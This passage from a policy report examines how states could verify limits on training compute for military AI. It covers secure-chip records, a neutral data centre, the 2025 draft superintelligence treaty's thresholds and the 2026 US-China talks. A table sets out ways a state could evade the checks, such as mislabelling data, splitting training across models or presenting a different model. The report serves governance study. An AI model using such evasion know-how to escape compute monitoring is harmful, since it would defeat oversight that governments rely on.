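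Harack and colleagues are more cautious about relying on people and see personnel checks mainly as a supplement to technical ones. They expect intelligence to show the broad outline of a rival's activity, such as its spending on chips and power, but not to provide steady access to the details of every computation. The sources who described Unit 8200's language model did so voluntarily, and a treaty can't guarantee such disclosures.

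### When the data is the secret

Most of these checks are harder when the training data is classified. A set of intercepts shows whose phones an agency can tap. A targeting dataset shows how good a military's cameras are and which enemy equipment its software can recognise. The weights are also sensitive, because models can memorise and reveal parts of their training data. An agency that gave Choi and colleagues' verifier everything the method requires would disclose the classified data.

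Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This helps with civilian laboratories, but a military would refuse inspectors access.

Harack and colleagues' answer is a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, maintain and guard together, and in which neither could see the other's data. Applied to the intelligence agency, it might work like this:

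1. During training, secure chips or network devices produce hashes of the data, code and weights. Only the hashes leave the agency.
2. The agency sends an encrypted copy of the real files to the neutral centre, whose computers confirm that they match the hashes.
3. Software that both sides have examined repeats random parts of the training and measures how much of the data belongs to the regulated field.
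4. The centre releases only the agreed result, for example that domain compute was below 10^23 operations, and destroys its copy.

This would solve the problem of reading the files, but software would still have to identify which ones contain intercepts, and the other state could not check its mistakes. The software could instead compare the dataset with public collections such as Common Crawl, counting anything it found there as general data and everything else as domain data unless the agency proved otherwise. Licensed books and office manuals would then count as domain data, so the limit would have to allow for them.

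Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If a state learns that the domain compute of a rival's model is above 10^23, it also learns that the rival has a very large archive. A series of well-chosen questions could reveal much more. The agreement would have to set the questions in advance and limit how often either side could ask them.

No such centre exists. Both sides would have to inspect and continuously monitor the hardware there and at the military site, and protect it against very skilled hackers. An army may not want foreign inspectors to know where its computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so later inspections would expose less.

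Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, deliberately using pessimistic assumptions. They judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years. Verification is therefore more promising for a large intelligence model trained in a known data centre than for the small detector on a drone.

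The table compares how the methods handle the five kinds of false declaration. The comparison assumes that the state cooperates with the check and the cryptographic proofs become practical to run.

| Method | Domain data called general | Dataset or stage left out | Work divided among models | Hidden parent model | Different model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records and repeated segments | Only if someone can examine the data | Yes, unless the addition is small | No, each record may be true | Yes, if the record must begin with random weights | Only by comparing the model in service |
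| Tests on the finished model | Sometimes, as a clue | Sometimes, as a clue | No | Sometimes, by comparing models | No |
| Signed records from secure chips | No, the label is still the state's | Yes, if every chip reports | Partly, by linking runs on the same chips | Yes, if the record names the starting weights | Yes, if the computer in service reports the model's hash |
| Cryptographic proofs | Only for data a classifier can recognise | Yes, for training on the declared model | No | Yes, if the proof covers the starting weights | Only by comparing the model in service |
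| Data-centre monitoring | No | Large stages only | Shows total computing, not its purpose | No | No |
| Inspectors, intelligence and whistle-blowers | Yes, if someone talks | Possibly | Possibly, through shared staff and budgets | Possibly | Possibly |

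## Could a reporting threshold become a limit between states?

A reporting threshold works within a country because the government that receives the report has power over the developer. Between states, it would become a limit only if they also agreed on a ceiling and on the consequences of exceeding it. The most detailed draft of such an agreement, from 2025, would probably restrict the large general-purpose models that are best at hacking but barely affect targeting models. The United States and China have started talking about AI, but nothing they have announced limits training.

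### When the developer is an army

Under the 2023 US order, companies reported to the Commerce Department, which could demand their records. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reporting requires some paperwork from a company and perhaps puts its trade secrets at some risk.

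A rival learns nothing if an army reports only to its own government, but reporting to the rival or to a joint body reveals something about the army's plans. If a report is false, the other state can only protest, impose sanctions or stop keeping its own side of the agreement. The threat to stop complying works only if the state that filed the report benefits from the other's restraint.

Civilian AI laws avoid the problem by excluding military work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. According to the Act's recitals, this is because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

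The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A contractor that sells its military ship detector to a port authority must comply with the Act for that use. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations and sells it to the public must notify the Commission even if a defence ministry is also a customer. If the ministry then trains its copy further on intercepted phone calls, that work falls outside the Act.

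The 2023 US order treated military AI separately. Its requirement to report models applied to companies, so an agency that trained its own model had nothing to file. Its guidance on how federal agencies use AI excluded national security systems, which are the government's systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The order told the president's advisers to draft a separate document on those systems, and Biden signed it in October 2024 as the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The memorandum applies mainly to government agencies, and the framework issued with it sorted AI by use and listed forbidden uses.

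These exclusions make sense domestically, because a president can find out what the Pentagon is training without a Commerce Department survey. But they leave negotiators with no legal text on how a military should report a training run.

### The 2025 draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty sets a low ceiling on all training and allows exceptions:

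- Above 10^22 operations, a state must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^23 operations, further training of an existing model is forbidden.
- Above 10^24 operations, all training is forbidden.

The highest limit is a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs by late 2026 if the trend has held. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

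A report would have to include all the training code and data, which staff of a new technical body could examine under supervision. Developers could use only training methods on an approved list. States would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. An exempt run could exceed even 10^24 operations. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

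The limits bind each state and everyone in its jurisdiction, including the military. The draft makes allowances for the military only in verification. At sites sensitive to national security, the technical body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

The draft also settles some of the counting questions that the 2023 order left open. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best settings all count as training if they change the model's weights. But the limits apply to each run, so the parties would still have to agree on when several runs on the same model count as one.

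Other proposals have the same basic design. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with at least one meeting a year in Geneva to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists a ceiling of 10^24 operations from Trager and others and one of 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. It also notes disagreement over whether to count compute used after pre-training.

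### A targeting model and a cyber fine-tune under the ceiling

The table applies the draft's limits to training runs discussed earlier.

| Training run | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's security training of an 8-billion-parameter model | 2.4 × 10^20 | No report |
| Largest YOLOv8 detector on Ukraine's 5 million frames, 500 passes | 1.9 × 10^21 | No report |
| 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion intercepted words | 6 × 10^21 | No report |
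| 170-billion-parameter model, 100 full-length attempts at attacking a simulated network | 1.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Trillion-parameter model on as much security text as Cisco used | 3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| 170-billion-parameter model, 1,000 attack attempts | 1.4 × 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Existing 170-billion-parameter model, further trained on 100 billion intercepted words | 1.4 × 10^23 | Forbidden |
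| ESM3, a protein model | Over 10^24 | Forbidden unless exempt |

The targeting model is well below the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate, on assumptions they call optimistic, that 16 H100s could do 10^22 operations in about a week. At that speed, the same chips would train the detector on Ukraine's images in about 33 hours, and the state would not have to declare them either.

This is deliberate, because the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI needs narrowing to exclude "obviously safe" software such as spellcheckers and image-recognition systems, and a vehicle detector is an image-recognition system. The exemption for self-driving vehicles could also help an army, since software that recognises people and vehicles to avoid them has much in common with software that finds them to attack.

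The limits matter more for cyber models. A fine-tune as small as Cisco's would go ahead without a report, but an agency that wanted to train a large model on hacking exercises would soon need approval. An American agency would have to show its exploits to international staff and get a Chinese inspector's signature, and a Chinese agency would need an American inspector's. Hardly any agency would apply, so the reporting threshold of 10^22 would act as the ceiling for secret work, although the treaty sets the formal limit ten times higher. An agency with a 170-billion-parameter model could train on about 70 full-length attack attempts before reaching the reporting threshold.

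The ban on new models above 10^24 operations would probably do more to limit cyber-offence than either of the lower limits, because the strongest hacking skills seem to come from general ability in very large models. It would not affect existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, many of them with open weights, and accept that states can't stop people from using those.

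By their own reasoning, time is running out for a treaty that limits only training. They argue that once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophic harm when run, governments must also control its use, which requires more invasive checks. They wrote in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and before OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber ability. Under a treaty that limits only training, a state that already had a model capable of catastrophic harm would keep its advantage.

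### Field ceilings, notices and limits on use

A government that doesn't want to halt commercial AI might prefer a lower compute ceiling that applies only to named military fields. That would not work for targeting models, which are so small that training compute can't distinguish them from civilian models. It would work better for models trained on classified text, but a ceiling of 10^23 operations would still allow all but very large models.

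If a ceiling applied only to one field, inspectors would also have to find out what data a model processed, which a general ceiling doesn't require. This is probably the best argument for a low general ceiling, even for people whose main concern is military AI.

States could instead notify each other of large training runs without limiting them or requiring permission. A notice might give the size, dates and location of any run above 10^25 operations, and whether it included training on hacking exercises or intelligence material. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full treaty in stages.

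Each state could compare the other's notices with its own intelligence, such as satellite images of data centres, and both could see which training runs a later ceiling would stop. But companies do most of the largest training runs, and rivals often know about these already. Small military runs would fall below the threshold and go unreported. A notice could also backfire by prompting a rival to speed up its own programme, for example if it revealed that a state was training a very large model on hacking exercises.

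Other agreements could limit what a model can do or how an army uses it, rather than how it is trained. A limit on capability needs a test, like the benchmarks Gupta and Reddie propose, and each side would have to believe the other's scores or test the other's models itself. An army would be reluctant to let a rival measure how well its weapons work.

A limit on use is much easier to agree to. Two states can promise that a person will approve every attack, and neither has to reveal anything about its models or change how it trains them. But the promise is hard to check, because the same software can often run with or without a human decision, and inspecting the model would not show which way the army uses it. An officer who approves each target within a few seconds might also satisfy the wording.

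### Why some want a ceiling and others refuse

Scher and colleagues begin with the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. They use compute as a proxy for a model's ability, and think states could enforce a limit on it because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. They add that governments unconcerned about extinction might still want a halt to prevent military instability or the misuse of powerful models.

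They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Parts of the draft itself support doubts about whether states could verify a ceiling. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so after three years a run just under the ceiling would match one that needed about 27 times as much compute at the start.

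To prevent this, the treaty would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose models and into more efficient chips. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence, which are much less precise than counting chips. The ban would not cover research on specific applications, so work on better targeting software could probably continue.

Another weakness of inspections on suspicion is that they would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them rely on their own intelligence agencies.

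Supporters can reply that a ceiling needs only a good chance of exposing any training run large enough to matter, not perfect verification. That seems achievable for models that need thousands of chips for months, though not yet with today's tools. The argument fails for a vehicle detector, which matters on the battlefield but needs only a single chip to train.

Governments that refuse limits mostly cite competition. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

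The argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in about six months. It is weaker against a joint ceiling, which would also stop the Chinese models that Bessent worries about. But a compute ceiling would require the country with more chips, currently the United States, to give up more.

China might have its own objection, because a treaty that tracked every advanced chip would resemble the American export controls that China already opposes. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

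### The talks of autumn 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a US-China AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which would next meet in November, and an agreement on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government's statement, as quoted there, mentions training compute or military models.

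The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, names no common auditor and specifies no testing method.

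The accord appears to contain no compute threshold and no commitment about military models. It asks companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure that the models do not hack systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording presumably does not cover hacking ordered by a government customer. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

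On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue with China to include sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reports. Sharing test methods could eventually help with a limit on capability, but he did not propose one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not discuss a definition. The next day Bessent gave the first public account of a military commitment. According to AsiaOne, he said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

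Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A drone strike on one vehicle would fall under the first phrase but probably not the others. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to conventional forces.

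Bessent said the commitment had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why the leaders could agree to it. Both countries can keep the commitment and still train any model they want.

No published account of these talks mentions a training threshold. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.
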